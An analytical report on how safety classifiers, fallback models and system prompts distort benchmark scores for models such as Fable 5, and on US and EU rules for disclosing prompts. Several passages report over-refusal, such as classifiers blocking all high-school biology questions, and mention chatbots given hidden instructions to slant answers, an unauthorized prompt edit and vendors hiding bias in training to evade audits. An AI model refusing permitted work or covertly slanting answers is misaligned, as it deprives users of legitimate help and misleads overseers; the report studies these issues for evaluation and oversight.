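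A review that covered only the application process would miss some exemptions. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic is trying to reduce false positives partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". If these signals make the classifiers more lenient for some accounts, two people can send the same request and get different treatment even though neither has applied for an exemption. The help page doesn't list the signals or explain how users can find out what Anthropic has concluded about them.

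## What evaluations measure when overrides are on, off or different

Anthropic sold the same weights under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer some of Fable's requests, so a test result labelled "Fable 5" could describe more than one system. Independent testers who tried Fable in June 2026 each had to decide how to score the questions it refused. On one science test, that decision alone changed the score from 93% to 56%.

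### What a score can describe

An evaluation can measure the trained model with its overrides switched off. The result shows what someone could do with the model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing its weights, so developers need this result to judge how dangerous the model is.

An evaluation can also measure the deployed system to show what customers get. Fable had at least two deployed systems, because Opus answered flagged requests in Anthropic's apps, while the API refused them by default.

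Some published scores mix two models' answers without giving the share that each contributed. Readers can't use such a score to judge the trained model, because another model earned part of it. They can't use it to predict their own results either, unless their requests resemble the test questions and take the same route. The score is

score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

where f is the share of questions diverted to the fallback model, a is the main model's accuracy on the questions it answered, and b is the fallback model's accuracy on the rest. If the tester counts refusals as failures, b is zero.

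The main model's accuracy on the questions it answered, a, is not the trained model's score either, because a safety classifier doesn't pick questions at random. Suppose a test has 60 physics questions, of which the model can answer 90%, and 40 biology questions, of which it can answer 70%. If the classifier diverts all the biology questions, a is 90%, but the trained model's score on the whole test would be

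0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%.

To find that 82%, a tester needs the model's answers to the diverted questions. Outsiders could get such answers from DeepSeek's models by downloading the weights and running them. For Fable, they would need Anthropic to give them access without the safeguards.

### How four testers handled Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, tested Fable before its release with Anthropic's support. It switched on fallback to Opus 4.8 and counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score. Vals AI, a testing company, did the same because it met so many refusals on the API, as its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

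The third test was *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks. Over 250 industry experts contributed projects from their own work, such as moving a running cheetah from one video into another. The testers ran Fable in Claude Code, which could switch to Opus partway through a task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

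| Tester | Treatment of refused questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus's answers | 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, with about 8% of tasks diverted |
| Vals AI | Published one score with Opus's answers and one with refusals as failures | 75.14% and 74.92% on the Vals Index; 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks Fable did alone from those Opus took part in | 22.8% alone, 17.6% with Opus, 22.0% overall |
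| ARC Prize | Ran no verified test | No score |

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests and one of the best-known testers, did not measure the model because of Anthropic's data retention rule. Anthropic's rule was to keep all prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform, for its safety work. ARC Prize shares its private questions with only a few trusted parties, because a test loses its value once developers can train on the questions. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing the questions over. The retention rule isn't an override, since it doesn't change any answer.

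When few questions are diverted, the mixture matters little. Fable scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, with 9% of the questions diverted. Even if Opus had answered every one of those correctly, Fable's accuracy on the rest would have been

(53% − 9%) ÷ 91% ≈ 48%.

Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole test, so fallback can't explain Fable's lead unless the questions Fable answered itself were easier than average.

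### What the GPQA Diamond scores imply

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, many of them in biology and chemistry. Vals AI's two scores differ so much that they reveal roughly how many questions Fable refused, provided they come from the same run. With refusals as failures, only Fable's correct answers count:

(1 − f) × a = 55.56%

With fallback, Opus's correct answers count too:

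(1 − f) × a + f × b = 93.18%

Subtracting the first from the second gives

f × b = 37.62%.

Opus can't have answered more questions correctly than it received, so f is at least 37.6%. Fable answered 55.56% of the test correctly, so it refused at most 44.4%. If both models were equally accurate on the questions they answered, f would be about 40%.

On this test, Fable's safeguards affected app users and API customers very differently. The deployed system scored 93.18% with fallback, so the safeguards could have lowered its score by at most 6.8 points. For API customers who hadn't switched on fallback, the score was another 37.6 points lower. The Batch reports that the model ranked second on the test with fallback and 94th without it. Anthropic reported 94% on the same test, close to the score with fallback.

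The overall Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index is a fair guide for customers whose work resembles its tasks, but a poor one for a chemist, who could lose two answers in five.

### The Agents' Last Exam figures don't agree

The Agents' Last Exam testers published more detail, but their figures conflict. The Batch reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. With the three pass rates, the formula gives a much lower share:

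22.0 = (1 − f) × 22.8 + f × 17.6

f = (22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%

Allowing for rounding, this figure could only be between about 14% and 17%. If Opus had taken part in 35% of the tasks, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%. The testers may have counted some refusals that did not lead to a switch, or based the 35% on a different set of tasks.

The benchmark's own leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, doesn't settle this because it has no column for fallback and no entry for Fable 5. It lists each model's reasoning effort, running time, output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) and harness (the program that lets the model use a computer). It also uses a newer set of 122 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from June.

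A lower pass rate on diverted tasks could mean that Opus did worse or that the tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% in the comparison with Fable's own tasks and 24.0% in the overall comparison. If the first figure covers only the tasks that Fable completed alone, the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5, and Opus or the switch itself is the likelier cause of Fable's lower pass rate. But the samples are small, and on the 150 tasks that Sun and colleagues made public, the two-point overall gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable would amount to three tasks.

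### Why refusal rates differ

Anthropic had said that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis recorded it in 8% of tasks, and Vals AI's GPQA scores imply that it happened on about 40% of questions. All three figures can be right because the rate depends mainly on what people ask. Artificial Analysis separately reported fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of office and other professional work.

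The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test with no named author, shows that blocking depends strongly on a question's subject. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 (36%) of 120 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, so the questions and the testing software were not the cause.

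Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and all the blocks were in that half. If only a tenth of the questions had come from those subjects, the same safeguards would have blocked about 7%. The 36% block rate therefore depends as much on the choice of questions as on Fable. The samples are also too small to show that questions on any subject are never blocked. None of the 15 computer security questions was blocked, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if the true block rate were 18%.

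Testers also measure fallback in different units. In September, Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 and reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of output tokens. The June rate of 8% was a share of tasks. If the software switches models halfway through eight of 100 equally long tasks, the same safeguards produce a fallback rate of 8% by tasks and 4% by tokens.

Switches to a fallback model partway through a task are common in some kinds of work. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The model had already run a median of four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the result reflects the work of both models.

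Some testers drop refused tasks altogether. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks and found Fable slightly ahead, by 92.9 points to 92.0. It had excluded 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished. With those scored as zero, Fable's average falls to

917 × 92.9 ÷ 943 ≈ 90.3.

Opus would then score higher overall if it had averaged more than about 32 points on the 26 extra tasks. Excluding those tasks is reasonable for comparing how well the two models do work they accept, but a customer choosing between the models also needs to know how often each will refuse.

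### Which configuration Anthropic tested

Anthropic tested both configurations for its system card, choosing between them "depending on context". It used Mythos 5 without the safeguards to show the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5 with them to show what general users would get. It promised to label each result clearly, but the first version mislabeled some Fable figures in three sections as "Mythos". Anthropic corrected the labels two days after release. Until then, readers would have mistaken the public product's performance for that of the model without its safeguards.

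The difference was especially large for hacking. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 roughly matched Opus. The Mythos result is the one to use when assessing whether the weights would be dangerous if stolen, but a company that wants to know whether Fable can test its defences needs the Fable result.

On ProgramBench, a programming test, Anthropic reported 84% to 93% for Mythos and 79% to 88% for Opus, but Fable's classifiers blocked the tasks. With fallback, every task would be diverted to Opus (f = 1), so the "Fable" score would be Opus's score.

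Fable's safeguards prevented outsiders from testing the trained model directly on biology or cybersecurity. The Batch concluded that they had made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly, but that goes too far for other subjects. Where the classifiers don't trigger, outsiders can compare Fable's results with Anthropic's figures for Mythos, and Anthropic reports that the two are broadly similar.

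### When the safeguards change but the name doesn't

A score can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), by the data company Mercor, reports that the model passed 65.5% of the software tasks in June, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. Mercor repeated its tests when Fable returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, and *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8%.

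If the later score has a similar margin, the margin for the difference is about

√(6.2² + 6.2²) ≈ 8.8 points,

so a fall of nearly 11 points is unlikely to be chance. The loss was also concentrated where a cybersecurity classifier might plausibly interfere. On tasks that involved building and connecting systems, Fable's pass rate fell by only two points. On those that involved diagnosing faults from a running system's logs and measurements, it fell from 69.7% to 50.3%.

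Mercor attributed the change to the classifier but published no fallback rate, so readers can only estimate how many tasks Opus took over. Opus 4.8 had scored about 26 points below Fable on the diagnostic tasks in June. If the diverted tasks were typical and Fable had done all the June tasks itself, the share needed to explain the fall is

(69.7 − 50.3) ÷ 26 ≈ 75%.

That is a very large share. Part of the loss may have come from interrupted work, or from Opus having to continue an investigation that another model had started. A count of the diverted tasks would have helped separate these explanations.

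Vals AI published such counts for the next model, in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90%, or 10.69% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so readers can work out both accuracies:

a = 28 ÷ (262 − 195) ≈ 42%

b = (60 − 28) ÷ 195 ≈ 16%

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, only 23 of 267 tasks involved fallback, and the same method gives 86% and 70%. The headline SRE Bench score of 22.90% mostly describes models other than Fable 5.1. The classifier may have diverted the harder SRE Bench tasks, so the results don't show that Fable is more than twice as good as the fallback models at this work. Vals AI could test this by running the fallback models on the 67 SRE Bench tasks that Fable did alone.

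### Election questions: the API and the app

Testers have had a similar problem with questions about voting. In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts asked each of five models 26 questions through its API. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that most raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. None of the models gave the correct answer that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at polling places.

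Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts called the analysis "meaningless" because it used APIs. He said the model tested, Llama 2, was for developers, and that Meta's public chatbot, Meta AI, had sent users to official sources for most of the same questions. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic said its planned election pop-ups would not appear through the API. OpenAI did not make this objection, and Mistral did not reply.

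The test was still meaningful, although Meta was right that it didn't measure Meta AI. Other companies build products on these APIs, and Llama 2 already powered chatbots on sites such as Poe, so a voter could get the model's answers in an app that lacked Meta AI's overrides.

Proof News then put six of the questions to the consumer chatbots. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI answered all six with a link to a government website and Gemini suggested a Google search. These replies weren't very informative, but they avoided the errors in the API answers. ChatGPT and Claude did not direct users to the voting sites their makers had promised, though both now gave the correct rule about the hat. Anthropic blamed the delay on bugs.

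The improvement in ChatGPT and Claude can't be attributed to overrides. Proof News tested GPT-4 through the API but the older GPT-3.5 in the free app, and the Claude app ran Claude 3 Sonnet. The second test also came weeks later, after Proof News had sent the companies the questions. To isolate the effect of the app's overrides, a tester would need to ask the same model new questions through both the API and the app on the same day.

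The dispute arose again before the 2026 US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

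The repeat on the web interface, which Proof News's first test lacked, answers much of Anthropic's objection but not all of it, because one safeguard is not part of the chatbot's text. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that points users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. If raters scored only the text, a wrong answer would count the same with or without the banner. A voter is better off seeing a wrong deadline under a link to the right one than seeing it alone, though it is still an error.

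Anthropic's own tests gave much better results because they measured something else. In one, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, declining the 300 harmful requests and helping with the 300 legitimate ones. That test measured compliance with Anthropic's election policy, so an answer could pass even if it contained an outdated fact.

In another, Anthropic checked whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time, so wrong answers given without a search could make up at most 8% of all answers. If Claude searched about as often in October, an error rate of one in three would mean either that Claude couldn't search for many of the test's questions or that it often got the answer wrong after searching.

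Anthropic also tested, with and without safeguards, whether its models could run a political influence campaign on their own. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half.

### Changing only the system prompt

An app and an API differ in several ways, so researchers can measure the effect of a system prompt more precisely by keeping the model, questions and settings the same and changing only the prompt.

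In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Kirsten, Zafar and Singh gave six commercial models information about people from 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The models described people differently, and made different decisions about them, depending on where the information appeared. Pasting a leaked system prompt into an ordinary message therefore doesn't reproduce the deployed system, even if every word is correct.

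Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos reports that the new model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the Claude.ai system prompt while it worked on a fix in training. A test on Claude.ai would therefore measure the repaired behaviour, while a test through the API without that prompt could find the original problem. Users of an app could also encounter it if the developer didn't write similar instructions.

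A prompt can also do damage that a company's tests miss, as Anthropic's first tests missed the 3% drop from its limit on the length of Claude Code's answers. Such a small loss is hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 65% of tasks and a prompt change lowers this by three percentage points. If the tester runs each version on a separate sample of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about

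√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.8 points.

The real loss is smaller than that. With 2,000 tasks for each version, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and a three-point loss starts to be distinguishable from noise. Using the same tasks for both versions and running each several times would also help. But a larger sample won't reveal the loss if the test leaves out the kind of work that the prompt harms.

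Outside benchmarks could easily have missed the Claude Code changes too. A test through the API would not normally have included Claude Code's system prompt. It could also have missed the tool's lower default reasoning effort, because many testers set the effort themselves. For instance, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 at its maximum setting, which is a sensible way to measure how well a model can perform but can't detect a change in the default that most users get.

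### What an evaluation report should state

To interpret a score, readers need to know which deployed system produced it. At a minimum, the report should include six things.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Access route | The app, coding tool, API or cloud service used |
| Date | When the test ran, and any known change to the overrides during it |
| Prompt | Any system prompt the tester added, whether the provider added its own, and settings such as reasoning effort and web search |
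| Filters | Which safety classifiers were active, and whether a flagged request led to a refusal, an error or another model |
| Fallback rate | How many tasks were diverted, to which model, and the score on each group |
| Account status | Whether the account was ordinary, pre-release, vetted or restricted |

Some developers already publish part of this. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, Google DeepMind reported a pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. It also specified the harness and the five-hour time limit, and said the test ran with "safety filters on". But without a refusal count, readers can't tell whether the filters caused the model to fail any tasks.

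Testers don't all have to use the same settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The same reasoning applies to fallback. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI handled it differently, and both approaches are useful to readers who know which one was used.

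The most useful record of fallback is a list showing, for each task, whether the software diverted it, at what point, and whether the final answer was correct. Readers could use this list to calculate the score with fallback, with refusals counted as failures, or with refused tasks left out. Testers can identify tasks by number, so they can publish the list without revealing private questions.

Testers won't always know every item in the table. They can't list a filter that the company keeps secret, so they should write "unknown" instead of implying that there was none. Account status is especially easy to overlook because a tester may not know how the company has classified the account. Artificial Analysis and Mercor tested Fable before launch, when the company knew who they were. Repeating a sample of the questions from an ordinary account after launch would show whether other customers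 get similar results.

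## Disclosure rules in the United States and the European Union

Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much to tell testers and users about their overrides. Since 2025 the US government has sought some of this information from companies that sell it language models. In the European Union, the AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models and the Digital Services Act covers online platforms. Most of the information disclosed under these rules goes to officials and auditors rather than users.

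### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", but does not govern what companies sell to the public. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

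Because of that exception, the neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule. A developer may build in a political judgment if it is open about that judgment. The order directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The prompt is only one option, so a vendor may be able to comply while keeping it secret.

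The order's first example of bias is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. According to the order, the model's training caused this. But a hidden instruction added to every image request could produce the same pictures, so an agency that wanted to know how hard the problem was to fix would also need to see any manual overrides.

### What agencies must request and what they may request

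On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions to agencies for carrying out the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memo M-26-04, requires agencies to request a minimum set of information from every vendor and allows them to request more if the planned use calls for it.

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
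|---|---|
| The acceptable use policy | System prompts that guide how the model responds, especially on uncertain or disputed matters |
| Model, system or data cards | The types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict |
| Guides and tutorials for users | Changes made to comply with another government's rules |
| A way for users to report biased or untruthful outputs | Results and methods of bias tests |
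| | Any classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning or filters that a reseller has added |

Nearly everything that would reveal an override is in the second column. The minimum package could reveal one if the developer chose to describe it. For example, an agency that asked for Claude Fable 5's system card in June 2026 would have received the passage on invisible safeguards. But model and system cards usually leave out system prompts, as Neumann and colleagues point out, so an agency that requested only the minimum from xAI would probably not have learned of the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

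The entry on resellers is useful because agencies often buy a model through another company, which may add its own prompt and filters. Each company may not know what the other has added, so an agency may have to question both to understand the deployed system. OMB acknowledges that how much a reseller can find out depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

OMB also advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. This is only advice, so an agency may not hear about a change to a prompt it has already read. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

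The memo does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies that download a model under a free, open-source licence don't have to apply the contract requirements, but should check the model before using it. Agencies decide whether to apply the rules to models they build themselves and to AI other than language models.

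### The memo in an Energy Department contract

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to contracting officers, includes a clause for them to insert in contracts. The clause makes OMB's optional request for system prompts a standing right. Whenever the government asks, the contractor must provide information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour.

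An accurate description of a chatbot's instructions can still omit an important instruction. For example, WhatsApp could have said that its support chatbot was told not to give legal advice, without mentioning that it was also told not to recommend contacting a regulator. The department would need to insist on the full text to rule out such omissions.

Contractors must also give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or "content-moderation configurations", if the changes are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. A new blocklist or a stricter classifier would often qualify. The list omits system prompts, so a contractor could argue that a new line about tone needed no notice because it was not a safety policy. Companies also can't give advance notice of changes they don't know about, such as the unauthorized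 edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

The clause partly makes up for this by requiring contractors to test for bias. They can, for instance, use "prompt pairs", asking the same question about two parties or groups and comparing the answers. They must repeat the tests every year and give the government a summary if it asks. If a contractor fails to correct a serious violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

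The letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, and it cites Microsoft Word and Excel as products that may be exempt. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department said applying the policy to research was complicated and promised further guidance.

### A notice rule based on effects

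The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, took longer to settle on its own clause. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft, would have required AI systems to show which model handled a request and why whenever intermediate steps such as routing were involved. Under this rule, a federal employee whose question was routed from Fable to Opus could have seen why.

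The draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing the government's requests because of a company's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required the company to retrain the model or alter its weights. The company would therefore have had to remove refusals caused by overrides but could have kept refusals the model learned in training. To enforce this, the government would have had to determine which kind each refusal was.

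Companies also criticized the later draft of June 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles". The final version took effect on October 19. It covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

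According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, this version of the GSA policy mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately. This requirement covers overrides as well as training, since a system prompt is part of a model's configuration.

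GSA's clause also requires contractors to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the outputs less truthful or useful. Because the duty depends on a change's effect, it could apply equally to a new prompt, classifier or set of weights. Mercor's score for Fable 5 fell by nearly 11 points after Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier stricter, and a federal customer could reasonably have expected to be told about that drop under this rule. The rule's weakness is that a company can report only the effects it detects, and Anthropic's own tests initially missed the harm from one line in Claude Code's prompt.

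The government therefore reserved the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can suspend use of a model at any time. These tests could reveal a change that the contractor missed or failed to report, though not necessarily its cause.

### Criticism of the federal rules

The contractors still do much of the checking themselves. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that OMB relies on evaluations by the companies that profit from good results. An earlier OMB memo called for independent evaluation of AI purchases, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat this for language models. GSA later reserved the right to test models, which partly addresses the objection, but agencies can use that right only if they have the staff and test questions to do so.

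Hickok's criticism about existing contracts is harder to answer. OMB told agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. In September 2025, xAI signed an 18-month agreement to supply Grok at $0.42 per agency. Unless an agency amended the agreement, it could run on the old terms until about March 2027. Hickok and other campaigners had urged OMB to act on Grok, citing its replies about white genocide and the Holocaust, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use.

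The memo requires agencies to give their own staff ways to report violations, which Hickok overlooks in complaining that reports of bad outputs usually reach only the vendor. The complaint does apply to members of the public, who may talk to a government chatbot without any way to report problems to the agency. They also can't see what the agency learned about the chatbot's overrides, because the memo doesn't require agencies to publish vendors' answers.

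### The prompt in Europe's model reports

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

That chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this group. Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe the model's intended behavior in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The description must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics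 it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

The AI Office sees the report, but the public doesn't. Neumann and colleagues note that the teams who evaluate the model should also get the description, including the prompt.

The measure refers to the system prompt in the singular, but a developer may have different prompts for its website, phone app, coding tool and API. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the developer must submit the prompts for all of its own products that use the model.

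Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, gives two reasons. One is that the report is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the developer's safeguards match the risks. In one version of Grok 4's chat prompt, xAI told the model to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user demanded a partisan answer to a political question. The API prompt had no such line. An official who saw only the chat prompt could overestimate the API's protection against political manipulation.

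The other reason is that signatories have agreed to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software a model will be built into. A developer can foresee its own app but usually not the prompts that outside companies will write, so Chan thinks the Code probably doesn't require those prompts. This is a sensible reading, but it is Chan's and not a ruling by the AI Office. If it is wrong, the Office could probably still ask for the prompts under Measure 10.1, which covers detailed descriptions of how a model is integrated into AI systems.

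Chan applies the same reasoning to conflicts between principles. A developer with 41 principles would have

41 × 40 ÷ 2 = 820

possible pairs, too many to discuss one by one. Chan therefore argues that the report needs to cover only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information. Another important conflict is between the user's instructions and text the model reads on a website, because an attacker can hide commands there.

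Measure 7.1 does not cover some overrides, even on Chan's broad reading. The Code defines a system prompt as material given to the model "before a user interaction begins". WhatsApp's hidden notes probably reached its chatbot later, when the chatbot looked up a help page, so they would not have counted as part of the system prompt. Chan also focuses on systemic risk, and a support bot that does not mention regulators is a consumer problem more than a systemic one.

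### Keeping the report accurate, and the Commission's powers

A prompt can change the day after the developer submits it. Neumann and colleagues criticize the Code for not requiring numbered versions, a change log or a new evaluation after a prompt update. Chan reads the definition more strictly, arguing that because a system prompt is the text the model actually receives, the one in the report has to match the one in use. The two views are compatible, since developers may have to keep the report accurate without having to keep the history officials would need to check it.

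To verify submitted prompts, Chan suggests that the AI Office ask developers whether the prompts are current and compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, though extracted text can be wrong. The Office could also request documents on how a company prevents unauthorized changes. Such documents would have been useful in xAI's case because they cover the process that failed as well as the resulting text.

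Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or other technical access, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of

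€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million,

so for the largest developers the percentage is what counts.

These powers also apply to companies that did not sign the Code. They must explain how else they meet the Act's requirements, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. So Meta could give the AI Office the same information about a system prompt in a different form, or argue that other evidence is enough.

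### What 287 papers say about governing by prompt

Both the American memo and the European Code treat prompt text as useful evidence about a model. Neumann and colleagues examined whether research supports that assumption. They searched the academic database Scopus for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. After removing duplicates and non-articles, they screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287.

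The researchers extracted claims from these papers about what "system-level instructions" can achieve. The term covers system prompts and other instructions that persist across conversations, outrank the user's or settle conflicts between prompts. For each claim, the researchers recorded the goal and whether the claim was that the instructions help or hinder it. They identified eight goals, six about the AI system and two about the prompt itself.

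| Goal | A claim in favour | A claim against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values more reliably than ones users define |
| Accessibility | People can change a model by editing ordinary text | They often can't predict what the edit will do |
| Adaptability | One model can take on many roles and subjects | Models lose track of instructions in long conversations |
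| Performance | Good instructions improve accuracy on some tasks | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking instructions makes behaviour more consistent | Models sometimes obey the lower-ranked instruction more reliably |
| Security | Defensive instructions block many attacks | Attackers can extract prompts, or use their own to break safeguards |
| Implementation of prompts | Repeated testing and revision improve them | Automatically written prompts can drift from the intended meaning |
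| Auditability of prompts | Documentation lets reviewers trace decisions | Frequent edits make it hard to know which version was active |

Opposite claims can both be true, because the studies used different models and tasks. The review collects claims and doesn't measure how often prompts work, so a long list of failures doesn't mean that prompts usually fail. Most of the models in papers from 2022 to 2025 are also old by now, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Neumann and colleagues reply that better models won't solve the whole problem, since several companies can add instructions to the same product and change them without telling one another. They are surely right, because even a model that follows instructions perfectly is hard to predict from one prompt if it receives three.

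The researchers warn mainly that prompt disclosure rules can create a "false sense of control". A regulator may read a prompt that tells the model to be neutral and conclude that the model is neutral. The company has then met its disclosure duty, but nobody has checked whether the model gives neutral answers. The researchers call this a "compliance illusion". They fault OMB in particular because its memo lists prompts among the things agencies may request but doesn't explain how to test a prompt's effect. The Code is somewhat better because, under it, the prompt goes to people who are already evaluating the model.

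### Prompts as evidence of intent

Officials may also want to read a prompt to find out what the company was trying to do. The American neutrality principle depends on what developers "intentionally encode". A test could show that Grok left Musk out of its answers about misinformation, but not whether anyone intended this. The instruction in its system prompt left little doubt that someone did. WhatsApp's instruction about regulators is equally plain, and it would be evidence of what the company wanted even if the chatbot had never followed it.

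Neumann and colleagues also doubt that readers can reliably infer intent from instructions. They have a point about vague instructions, since "Be helpful" could mean almost anything and a prompt written by software may not express anybody's considered view. Explicit orders are much easier to interpret, and investigators would most want to find those. They would still need a record of approvals, because the wording of an order shows that somebody wanted the result but not whether that person acted for the company.

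A clean prompt is much weaker evidence than an incriminating one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 vendors deliberately slant their models, five through the prompt and five through training. An auditor who reads all 100 prompts catches the first five. Among the other 95, the share that slant their models is

5 ÷ 95 ≈ 5%,

compared with 10% before the audit. Reading the prompts has halved the risk in the remaining group but not removed it. Once vendors know that auditors will read their prompts, the dishonest ones have a reason to slant their models in training instead, and a clean prompt then proves even less.

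Neumann and colleagues would keep disclosure, but they want regulators to treat the disclosed text as a starting point, require tests of the whole system, and keep a record of prompt versions with the reason for each change. The Energy Department's yearly checks and GSA's right to run tests are steps in this direction, although neither requires a full history of the prompts.

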